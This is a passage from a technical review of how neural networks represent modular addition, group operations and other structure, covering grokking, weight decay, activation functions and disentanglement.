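McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these solutions are versions of one algorithm. They describe it in terms of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to split a modulus into factors that share no divisor greater than 1 and solve the problem for each factor separately. For example, 8 + 9 is 17, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4. Modulo 12, the first remainder allows 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the second allows 1, 5 and 9. Only 5 is in both sets, so it is the answer. Each set of numbers that share a remainder is called a coset.

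Circles can represent cosets exactly. For p = 12 and k = 4, each step is a third of a turn, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 land on the same point. For k = 3, each step is a quarter turn, so 1, 5 and 9 coincide. Adding the scores from these two circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

A prime modulus cannot be split into smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on one of the circles. In the example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at k = 1; 5, 2 and 6 at k = 2; and 0, 2 and 4 at k = 3. Only 2, the correct answer, is in all three groups. The network achieves a similar effect by adding graded scores rather than intersecting sets.

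The theory also estimates how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m random frequencies of equal strength, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln p - 2 ln(2 - 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) - 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for p = 113, and eight for a modulus ten times larger. In the trained transformers and in multilayer perceptrons with trainable embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every frequency. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number, for reasons McCracken and colleagues do not know.

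The best evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem comes from the modulus 66, where every architecture preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. However, networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not divide the modulus, and a Chinese Remainder solution would need several. The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. Any unit whose input is a single wave meets it, because the unit is active on a run of neighbours, so finding approximate cosets adds little to finding the waves. The account works better as a common description of the known solutions than as proof of a separate mechanism.

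### Whether the clock exists

Several of the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice, and that networks with constant attention use the same geometry as those with learned attention.

Their argument starts from the inputs to first-layer units, which they model as

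cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If φ₁ = φ₂ in every unit, expanding the cosines shows that the units' inputs all depend on two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. Across all pairs (a, b), these numbers fill a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. If the two phases are independent, the units' inputs depend on four numbers, and the pairs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) because the angles of a and b vary separately. The clock algorithm would put every pair on a single circle.

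Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the trained clock network of Zhong and colleagues and found a disc in it. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance among first-layer units of one frequency. They then compared the phases in at least 703 networks. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the phase distributions for networks with constant and learned attention were 0.02 apart, and each was about 0.1 from the distribution for networks that only added the embeddings. A fourth design, which concatenated the two embeddings, learned a torus.

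The disc in the original clock network is direct evidence against a clock at that layer. The theorem is weaker support because its assumed formula for a unit has no product terms, which rules out the clock from the start. The two networks' outputs also differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that the score of the right answer depends strongly on a - b, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock. A shared disc in the first layer does not by itself explain this difference.

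McCracken and colleagues may disagree with Nanda and colleagues partly because they measured at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to hidden units after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of simple waves before it. Applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates product terms, so both fits can be right. The conflict is sharper over attention, because Nanda and colleagues also found product terms in two attention heads, which come before the ReLU.

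### Permutations and other groups

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It represents each operation a by a matrix ρ(a), so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the combined operation. The score of c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a+b-c), twice the score above.

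In a network trained on S₅, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. Networks trained on seven different groups all seemed to use the same algorithm, but the sets of matrices they used varied with their random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks learn solutions from a common family, but which solution a given network learns is partly arbitrary.

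*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. Almost every unit received only a few distinct values from each input, one for each coset of a subgroup. Suppose a unit tests whether two rearrangements in succession move object 5 to place 1. The first moves object 5 to some place j, and contributes -4, -2, 0, 2 or 4 for j = 1 to 5. The second moves whatever is in some place i to place 1, and contributes 4, 2, 0, -2 or -4 for i = 1 to 5. The contributions sum to zero exactly when i = j, meaning object 5 ends up in place 1. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each object and place, identify the combined rearrangement.

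Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts. They found that the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues rearrange a small, fixed set of learned vectors. For S₅, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The small number of vectors explains why units receive only a few values.

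Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program ran three times faster than testing every pair of inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks. The guarantee was below 95% for the rest, so the explanation may be incomplete for those networks. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

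The dispute over universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks reach similar internal solutions, is partly about how much detail to use when comparing those solutions. McCracken and colleagues reject the matrix algorithm as a universal explanation and conjecture that exact or approximate cosets appear for every group. But they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations, so most groups remain untested. The frequencies in their algorithm also depend on chance, which agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that details vary between networks.

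### Which parts are discrete

There are only p input symbols, so the number of points is necessarily finite. Their even spacing around a circle is meaningful structure, since random vectors would not have it.

Any list of p values is a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies, so even random embeddings would show all of these frequencies. The informative result is that a few frequencies carry nearly all the strength, either in the whole network or in each unit. McCracken and colleagues found a few exceptions to whole-number frequencies in very wide networks, where some units had a frequency that was half of a whole number.

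The circle is continuous. If an experimenter placed one input halfway between 5 and 6 and the other at 4, the ideal algorithm with k = 1 would put the sum halfway between 2 and 3 and score both equally. Unlike the one-unit tanh network for parity, this algorithm does not pull intermediate points towards the nearest number. It rounds only at the end, when it chooses the highest-scoring answer. The strengths and phases of the waves also vary continuously, although some networks learn nearly binary square waves (see the next section).

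Whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm also affects which inputs share a hidden state. With p = 59, an ideal clock sends all 3,481 pairs to 59 points on each circle, one for each answer. An ideal pizza has 1,770 distinct midpoints, because only (a, b) and (b, a) coincide. In the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied, most designs still produced a ring with some width at the output, so pairs with the same answer had not fully merged even there. This fits van Rossem and Saxe's earlier finding that their transformer for modular addition kept gaining distinct hidden states throughout training.

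## How the arithmetic structure forms during training

Modular addition is a good task for studying how structure forms, because a network often memorises its training pairs long before it can add pairs it has not seen. The delay lets researchers check whether the waves and circles appear before or after the network generalises.

### Grokking

In these experiments, researchers train a network on some of the p² pairs, hold out the rest, and track accuracy on both sets during training. In grokking, training accuracy reaches 100% early, while held-out accuracy stays low for a long time before it also reaches 100%. Power and colleagues discovered the effect in 2022. Later that year, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues described a transformer for p = 53 in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. After 1,000 steps, it got every training pair right but only 10% of the held-out pairs. After 20,000 steps, it got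 every pair right.

Liu and colleagues classify a run as grokking if training accuracy and held-out accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, and held-out accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps later. They classify a run with a shorter gap as ordinary learning. The gap depends heavily on training settings. With enough dropout, which switches off random units during training, their transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the gap disappeared.

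### Equal sums and evenly spaced embeddings

Liu and colleagues proposed that generalisation comes from regular embeddings. Their argument uses ordinary addition and a simplified network, which adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the total to a decoder that produces the answer:

output = Dec(E_i + E_j)

Suppose the training set contains two pairs with the same sum, i + j = m + n, and the network answers both perfectly. Then Dec(E_i + E_j) equals Dec(E_m + E_n). If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, it follows that

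E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n

If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram. The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so a network that has learned one sum also gets the other right, even if that pair was not in its training data.

With the numbers 0 to 5 there are 21 pairs, ignoring order. A few of them fix all six embeddings:

| Training pairs | Sum | Constraint |
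|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), (1, 1) | 2 | E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1 |
| (0, 4), (1, 3) | 4 | E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3 |
| (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3) | 6 | E_1 + E_5 = E_2 + E_4 = 2E_3 |

With E_0 as the origin and d as the step from E_0 to E_1, the constraint for sum 2 gives E_2 = 2d, and the one for sum 4 gives E_4 = E_3 + d. Substituting these into E_2 + E_4 = 2E_3 gives E_3 = 3d, so E_4 = 4d and E_5 = 5d. The embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, forming a one-dimensional integer lattice. Liu and colleagues count eight training samples in this example, but their list includes (2, 4) twice, so seven pairs are enough.

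Even when the numbers are evenly spaced on a line, the decoder still needs an example of each sum. These seven pairs cover only the sums 2, 4 and 6, and the only new pair they settle is (2, 2). Adding one example of each of the other eight sums would give 15 training pairs, enough to determine all 21 answers.

Liu and colleagues predicted how fast the line forms by replacing the real training loss with a simpler one. It is the average of |E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|² over the parallelograms that the training set implies, divided by the total squared length of the embeddings. Under this loss, deviations from the line shrink exponentially, and the slowest-shrinking deviation determines how long the network takes to generalise. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that a random training set usually determines a line only if it contains more than about 40% of the pairs. Trained networks had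 the same threshold, and above it they formed the line faster with more data.

The argument does not extend to modular addition. If all pairs with the same sum modulo p had to satisfy E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, the step from each number's embedding to the next would be the same. The p steps from 0 back to 0 must sum to zero, so each step would be zero and all the numbers would have the same embedding. In a network that adds its embeddings, the decoder must therefore give the same output for different inputs, as the pizza algorithm does for midpoints along one line. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring distances by the decoder's response instead. In their transformer for p = 53, a circle became visible just as held-out accuracy reached 100%, but this timing does not show that one caused the other.

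### Competing frequencies

He et al. explain the single frequency in each trained unit as the winner of a competition among all the frequencies in the unit's random initial weights. Let φ and ψ be the phases of one frequency in a unit's input and output weights. The trained network has ψ = 2φ, so D = 2φ - ψ measures the mismatch. For squared activations and small initial weights, they proved that cos D governs how fast the frequency grows, while D moves towards zero at a speed that depends on sin D. A frequency also grows faster as it gets stronger, so one that starts strong and well matched outgrows the others.

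The grokking experiment used 75% of the pairs for p = 23 as training data, with strong weight decay. During memorisation, which ended at about step 2,200, training accuracy reached 100% and held-out accuracy about 70%. The network treats a + b and b + a identically, so it could answer the roughly 72% of held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set without really generalising. It failed completely on the rest. Even so, a single frequency had begun to stand out in each unit, alongside traces of others.

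From then until about step 10,000, the stray frequencies faded and the held-out loss fell sharply, although the norm of the weights kept growing. After that, the training loss was close to zero, the norm shrank, and held-out accuracy rose slowly to 100%. He and colleagues credit weight decay with removing the stray frequencies throughout. The growing norm rules out the simplest version of this idea, in which a network generalises because its weights as a whole get smaller.

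A separate experiment indicates how much harm stray waves can do. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) gave a linear output layer a fixed set of waves of the form cos(2π(ra + sb)/p), with the matching sines. They trained the layer to compute a - b modulo 97 from 3,763 of the 9,409 pairs. The task requires only the wave with r = 1 and s = -1. They always included that wave and varied the number of others.

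| Waves available | Best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,369 | 99.9% |
| 2,401 | 91.2% |
| 3,249 | 50.6% |
| 4,225 | 18.5% |
| 6,561 | 6.6% |

The waves are uncorrelated over all 9,409 pairs, but on a sample of n pairs, each wave has a small chance correlation with the right one. The square of this correlation averages at most 1/n, but thousands of these correlations add up. When Kam and colleagues kept the set of 4,225 waves but turned off all except the 1,089 with the lowest frequencies, accuracy returned to 100%.

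These failures were permanent because, with this much weight decay, even the best solution training can find is wrong. Xu, Vardi and Safran have proved that the same kind of training groks when the features are random instead of waves, after a delay that grows as 1/λ for weight decay λ. Kam and colleagues tested only one value of λ and expect the delay to return for waves as λ approaches zero. Their features were also fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how a network learns waves. But it does show that having the right wave is not enough if too many others remain, which supports the idea that pruning is important.

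### Solutions hidden in networks that have only memorised

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) tested whether a network that has only memorised already contains the solution. The network had 256 ReLU units and was trained with weight decay on 30% of the pairs for p = 97. At the end of training, the input weights of most units formed nearly square waves. Almost every weight was close to A or -A, with A about 0.45, and intermediate values occurred only where the sign changed. The total input to such a unit is therefore usually close to 2A, 0 or -2A, and the ReLU outputs about 0.9 or 0. The hidden states should then be nearly binary, unlike those of a network with smooth waves.

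Swaroop next built an idealised copy of the network. The copy kept each unit's main frequency and phases, but used perfect square waves as input weights and cosines as output weights. When the real network had just memorised its training set, it got less than 0.01% of the held-out pairs right, while its copy got 81.3%. Another network, trained with 30% of its labels wrong, never generalised. At the end of training, it scored 0.23% and its copy scored 95.5%.

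Useful frequencies and phases thus appear before generalisation, but much of the copy's success comes from the idealisation, which gives every unit a perfect wave of equal strength and so removes all the stray frequencies by hand. Swaroop also built a network of the same size from scratch, with random input phases and each output phase equal to the sum of the unit's two input phases, and it scored 98.5%. The memorising network therefore mainly contributed the matching of phases and frequencies. A copy of an untrained network would show how much of that matching arises by chance. The square shape, which sharpened later in training, matters less, since the copy of the memorising network still scored 76.6% with cosines for the input weights as well.

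In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) fitted a new output layer to the hidden states of the training pairs at intervals during training and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs. They did not install this layer in the network, so the test left the hidden states unchanged. In all 20 of their networks for p = 31, the refitted layer reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500, while the networks themselves reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. Most of the right answers could therefore be computed from the hidden states at least 3,000 updates before the networks' own output layers produced them.

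Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% and every training pair stayed correct, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. The share of the variation in hidden states that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%, compared with 40% in the ideal network with squared activations. The loss could stay nearly flat during this learning because it depends on both correctness and confidence on the training pairs, and average confidence hardly changed.

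These runs used an unusual training rule that gives every update the same length before weight decay, however small the gradient. The weights could therefore keep moving while the loss was flat. The order of events also varied between architectures. In all 30 transformers that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested, the refitted layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network did.

### Is weight decay the cause?

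Many accounts of grokking give weight decay the main role. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths, for p = 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
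| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

In the middle of the range, simple arithmetic roughly predicts the delay. If weight decay acts alone, each step multiplies the weights by 1 - ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The squared norm of the weights then falls from its value at memorisation, V_mem, to its value after generalisation, V_post, in about

log(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the squared norm fell from 13,419 to 1,942, which gives 9,700 steps; the measured delay was about 12,100. With λ = 1, the formula gives about 1,150 steps and the measured delay was about 990. For λ = 0.01 it would give something like 100,000, so the failures at weak decay may only mean that training ended too soon.

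Other studies also find that the strength of weight decay matters. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay was the dominant factor and worked only within a narrow range. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a threshold for the formation of waves.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain how weight decay could lead to new features as well as shrinking old ones. It prevents a network from fitting its training targets perfectly, and the error that remains can continue to change the features. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how easily small changes in the weights move the outputs in each direction. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and squared loss, a component of the target with kernel strength Λ has the fraction

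2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

left unfitted, with λ in suitable units. If λ is 0.01, the fraction is 2% for a component with Λ = 1 and 50% for one with Λ = 0.02. The largest relative errors are thus in the components that the current features represent worst. In modular addition these can include the waves in the correct answer, and the remaining error then strengthens them.

The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and on a smaller grid of transformers. But the timing cannot confirm the mechanism because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features have the same delay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives this delay for linear models whose weights can move in some directions without changing any training prediction. Only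 weight decay acts on the weights in those directions, so it alone determines how long they take to settle.

Several results show that weight decay is not necessary. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction with no weight decay, while the weight norm rose continuously. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a network without weight decay on 80% of the pairs, and it reached perfect held-out accuracy. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical model in which the delay before generalisation can occur without weight decay, although weight decay can change the delay or prevent generalisation.

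### From lazy to rich learning

A rival account describes grokking as a shift from lazy to rich learning. In lazy learning, the weights change so little relative to their size that the hidden features stay almost as random as they were at the start, and the network fits the training pairs by recombining these features. In rich learning, the features themselves change. Pracher and colleagues report that Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) could produce or remove grokking in modular addition and other tasks by adjusting how lazy the network was.

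The two accounts are compatible. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a result by Lyu and colleagues (2024), in which a network with large initial weights leaves the lazy regime after a time proportional to (log α)/λ, where α is the scale of those weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. Weight decay then determines when the change happens, though other influences might also cause it. Linear models with fixed features can grok, so the delay doesn't require rich learning either, although the waves do, because random features have to change to become waves. Weight decay is therefore best understood as one common way to keep features changing after memorisation and to remove the frequencies that the solution doesn't use.

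### Networks that skip the delay

Changing the architecture can remove the delay, with or without weight decay. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) trained transformers on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. One design rescaled every hidden vector to length 1 and limited the size of the output scores, so the network could not store information in the lengths of its vectors. A standard transformer took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise. The unit-length design took 2,400 with weight decay and 2,480 without, and its training and held-out accuracy rose together.

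Fixing the attention weights at equal values also removed the delay in all ten runs of an otherwise standard transformer. Across the successful designs, keeping only the five strongest frequencies left accuracy above 99%, so these networks found the same kind of solution as those that grok. The waves can therefore form without a long period of memorisation.

Yildirim also supplied the waves before training by setting ten dimensions of the embeddings to cosines and sines at five frequencies. In the unit-length design with weight decay, this reduced the average only from 2,400 epochs to 2,120. If forming regular embeddings were the main obstacle, as in the theory of Liu and colleagues, the reduction should have been larger. The network presumably took most of the remaining time to learn how to use the embeddings.

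The unit-length design does not help with every task. On the S₅ permutation task, networks with this design memorised the training pairs but failed to generalise in all 20 runs of up to 100,000 epochs, while standard transformers generalised in 16 of 20. Solutions to that task rely on cosets or larger matrices rather than circles, so a constraint that suits circles can prevent a network from learning other structures.

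### Whether structure comes before generalisation

Hwang and Park report that memorisation comes first, then symmetry, then visible geometry. They measure symmetry by comparing a network's predictions for calculations that should agree, such as a + b and b + a, or (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). In 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect held-out accuracy once the disagreement fell below a certain level. This is partly true by definition, since a network that always adds correctly must give matching answers in both cases. Better evidence is that adding a penalty for disagreement to the training loss made networks generalise sooner, by up to two orders of magnitude in runs without weight decay.

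In most of their runs, a clear circle became visible only after the embeddings had collapsed into fewer dimensions, by which time the network already generalised. This seems to conflict with the studies that found structure early, but the answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Timing relative to generalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Matched frequencies and phases in single units | Before | Swaroop |
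| One main frequency per unit, with noise | Before | He and colleagues |
| Accuracy of a refitted output layer | Before in networks with one hidden layer, after in transformers | Kumar and Sankaranarayanan |
| Share of hidden-state variation that depends on a + b | Rises during it | Kumar and Sankaranarayanan |
| Circle in a plot of the embeddings | At the same time | Liu and colleagues |
| Circle in a plot of the embeddings | Usually after | Hwang and Park |
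| Removal of the last stray frequencies | During the final rise to 100% | He and colleagues |

The two studies of circles plot the embeddings along the directions in which they vary most. A circle that accounts for little of the variation doesn't appear in these plots until the other variation has shrunk, even if the network's answers already depend on the circle. A frequency analysis of each unit can detect the corresponding wave much earlier. The waves therefore start to form before the network generalises, and the clean circle appears later. A plot without a circle doesn't prove that the network has only memorised its training data.

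## Experiments that change the training conditions

Besides weight decay, researchers have varied other training conditions that can shape hidden states: the noise inside a network, its activation function, the penalty on its activity, the loss function and the outputs it has to produce. The most informative experiments change one condition, hold the rest fixed and compare the resulting hidden states.

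### Noise in the hidden units

Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained recurrent networks with 20 tanh units on nine regular languages, including parity and the seven Tomita languages, and on addition in base 2 and base 4. During training they added noise inside the tanh:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + h_{t-1} ∘ X + b)

Here X is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

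A tanh unit is less sensitive to noise near the ends of its range. A disturbance of 0.5 changes its output by 0.46 when its input is 0, but a disturbance of -0.5 changes its output by only 0.008 when its input is 3. Training also included a penalty on the weights, which pushes units towards an output of zero. Because the formula multiplies the noise by the unit's previous output, a unit whose previous output was zero receives no noise. A unit can therefore give a steady output either by saturating or by staying at zero.

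In the network for Tomita language 3, four units were always close to 1 or -1, the other 16 stayed near 0, and the hidden states formed eight clusters. The network for base-4 addition had six active units and 14 clusters. For any given input symbol, all the points in a cluster moved to the same next cluster, so Oliva and Lago-Fernández could read off a transition table. For language 3, minimisation reduced the eight states to five, the number in the smallest automaton for the task, whose strings included an extra separator symbol. In the addition network, only one unit fed back into the hidden layer. It presumably stored the carry, the only information needed from one digit to the next.

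These networks were trained with noise on strings of at most 100 symbols. Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested 20 networks per task on strings of a million symbols, and accuracy stayed at 100%, including on a memory task that requires the network to remember the first symbol throughout. An LSTM trained without the noise started to fail at about 300,000 symbols on language 3, and much earlier on the memory task.

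The LSTM is a poor control because it differs from the noisy networks in architecture as well as noise. Two typical tanh units provide more direct evidence. The one trained without noise used the whole range from -1 to 1, while the one trained with noise used only the extremes. The experiment goes beyond Casey's theorem by showing that gradient descent can find a network that withstands noise, and that the network's separate regions can contain tight clusters.

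### Tanh and ReLU

ReLU units cannot saturate at the upper end, so the choice of activation function should also matter. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi tested this in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), using four groups of inputs, each scattered around a random centre. A network with one hidden layer was trained to output 0 for two groups and 1 for the other two. The hidden layer could keep all four groups apart or bring together those with the same output.

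To measure this, let K_Z contain the dot products between all pairs of hidden states, and K_Y those between all pairs of correct outputs, after subtracting the averages. The target alignment is

Tr(K_Z K_Y) / √(Tr(K_Z K_Z) × Tr(K_Y K_Y))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the four groups sit at two points, one for each answer, the alignment is 1. If all four are equally far from one another, it is 0.58.

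Tanh networks had higher target alignment, while ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. Alleman and colleagues also tried to read other groupings from the hidden states, such as the first and third groups against the second and fourth. These groupings became harder to read during training in tanh networks and easier in ReLU networks.

The slope of the activation function explains the difference. Each training step changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by an amount proportional to

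Δw = Σ ε_i f′(w·x_i) x_i, summed over the inputs i

where f′ is the slope and ε_i is the output error multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. Suppose x₁ and x₂ require the same answer, and w·x_i is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The slope of tanh is 0.07 at 2 and 1 at 0, so x₂ has 14 times as much influence and the unit's response to it catches up. In a ReLU unit with values of 2 and -0.5, the slopes are 1 and 0. Only x₁ affects the weights, and the unit specialises further in x₁.

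Unlike ReLU, tanh is flat at both ends and symmetric around zero. To separate these properties, Alleman and colleagues used a clipped ReLU, min(max(x, 0), 1), which is flat at both ends but not symmetric around zero. It behaved almost exactly like tanh. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect, so flatness at both ends is the main cause of the difference between tanh and ReLU results.

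The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, though its size varied. But target alignment measures how the groups are arranged, not whether each forms a tight cluster.

### How parallelograms form

If a network has to output two yes-or-no properties, its hidden states can form a parallelogram with one direction for each property. This is the smallest two-dimensional piece of an integer lattice. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved the training dynamics exactly for a simple linear network whose inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue).

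Let s be 1 for squares and -1 for circles, and c be 1 for red and -1 for blue. The average hidden state of each of the four groups is

h(s, c) = h₀ + s u + c v + sc w

where u encodes shape, v encodes colour, and w encodes an interaction between them. Yang and colleagues assume that these vectors are perpendicular. The difference between squares and circles is 2(u + w) for red shapes and 2(u - w) for blue ones. The cosine of the angle between these two differences is

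α = (‖u‖² - ‖w‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖w‖²) = (1 - ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = ‖w‖²/‖u‖²

If w is zero, α is 1 and the four averages form a parallelogram. If ν is 0.25, α is 0.6.

With one hidden layer, the strength λ of each part (proportional to its squared length) grows according to

dλ/dt = 2γ λ λ_x λ_y / (1 + γλ)²

Here λ_x and λ_y are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and in the correct outputs, and a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. When λ is large, the right-hand side is close to 2λ_x λ_y/(γλ), so λ grows in proportion to √(λ_x λ_y t). The ratio ν therefore approaches √(ν_x ν_y), where ν_x and ν_y are the ratios for the inputs and the correct outputs, and α approaches

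(1 - √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the correct outputs are just the two labels, they contain no interaction and ν_y is 0. Then w stays at its initial size while u grows, so α approaches 1. The same equation implies that scatter within a group also stays at its initial size if it is irrelevant to the output, so the groups become tighter relative to the distances between them as their averages move apart.

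Depth helps when the outputs are more regular than the inputs. For example, with ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, the final α in the last hidden layer is 0.67 with one hidden layer and 0.86 with four. Measurements during training can be misleading, because small initial weights can keep α near 1 for a long time before it falls to its final value.

Yang and colleagues also extended the theory to very wide nonlinear networks. With a smooth function similar to tanh, the final α can be close to that of the linear network. With ReLU and ν_y = 0, the final α reaches 1 only if ν_x is at most 1, so the arrangement of the inputs matters more, as Alleman and colleagues had found. The derivation assumes that the output layer is always the best one for the current hidden states, but small image classifiers without this restriction still matched two of the theory's predictions. The final α rose with depth, and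 the highest α during training fell as the initial weights got larger.

The theory also predicts that both kinds of activation function make α smaller than it was in their input vectors. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, on 18 translation relations such as English to Spanish. Replacing one layer's activation function with the identity raised α for all 18.

### Energy costs and separate variables

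A parallelogram can lie at any angle to the axes, so each unit may still respond to both properties. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that each unit in a linear code for independent variables responds to at most one variable if activations cannot be negative and the average squared activity is as low as possible for a given variance.

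Suppose two independent variables e₁ and e₂ range from -1 to 1 and have mean 0. One code uses the mixed units 0.8e₁ - 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. Each unit can fall to -1.4, so it needs an added constant of 1.4 to stay nonnegative. Units that carry e₁ and e₂ separately need a constant of only 1. Both codes have the same total variance, but the constants add 2 × 1.4² = 3.92 to the average squared activity of the mixed code and only 2 to that of the separate code.

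Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables. The variables ended up in separate units only when training combined all three of non-negative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. A penalty that favoured sparse activity did not separate them. In deep ReLU networks whose inputs were a nonlinear function of the variables, only the later layers separated them.

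A second theorem covers networks whose inputs are mixtures of the variables. The published version omitted necessary assumptions. The corrected version requires the activations to be linear functions of the variables and the total size of the output weights to be fixed.

Dorrell and colleagues found that whether variables should share a unit depends on whether their extreme values occur together, and that variables need not be independent to favor separate units. Take two uncorrelated variables with mean 0 and a minimum of -1, and a unit that adds them. If both can be -1 at once, the unit needs a constant of 2 to keep its activity from going negative. The square of that constant is 4, while two separate units need constants of 1 each, whose squares add up to 2. If the sum never falls below -1.2, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1.2, and its square, 1.44, is less than the total for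 separate units.

Dorrell and colleagues turned this comparison into an exact condition for linear networks. They then built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed, and trained networks behaved as predicted. The theory requires the network to reproduce its variables perfectly. If some error is allowed, very rare points no longer affect which code is best.

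Nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. In one task, a ReLU network received an image with one lit pixel and was trained to identify which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. With the energy penalties, separate units encoded region and position when all 81 combinations occurred. Removing combinations at the corners of the 9 by 9 table led units to encode both variables. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing, even when they made region and position just as dependent.

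Recurrent networks trained to produce two oscillations either separated or mixed them, depending on the ratio of their frequencies. If one is cos t and the other is cos 2t, the second reaches -1 only when the first is 0, so their minima never coincide and the best code mixes them. If the ratio is irrational, the oscillations come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the best code keeps them separate.

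*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) showed that many optimisation problems of this kind are convex, so a search cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

These experiments give strong evidence about modules but do not explain discreteness by themselves. They show how much modules can shorten a description. In the pixel task, nine values for region and nine for position replace a list of 81 combinations.

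### Losses that measure distance

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, compares a hidden state h with a weight vector w_i for each answer by their dot product. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of the right answer reaches 1 only if its score is infinitely far ahead, so training can keep enlarging the weights. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced the dot products with distances:

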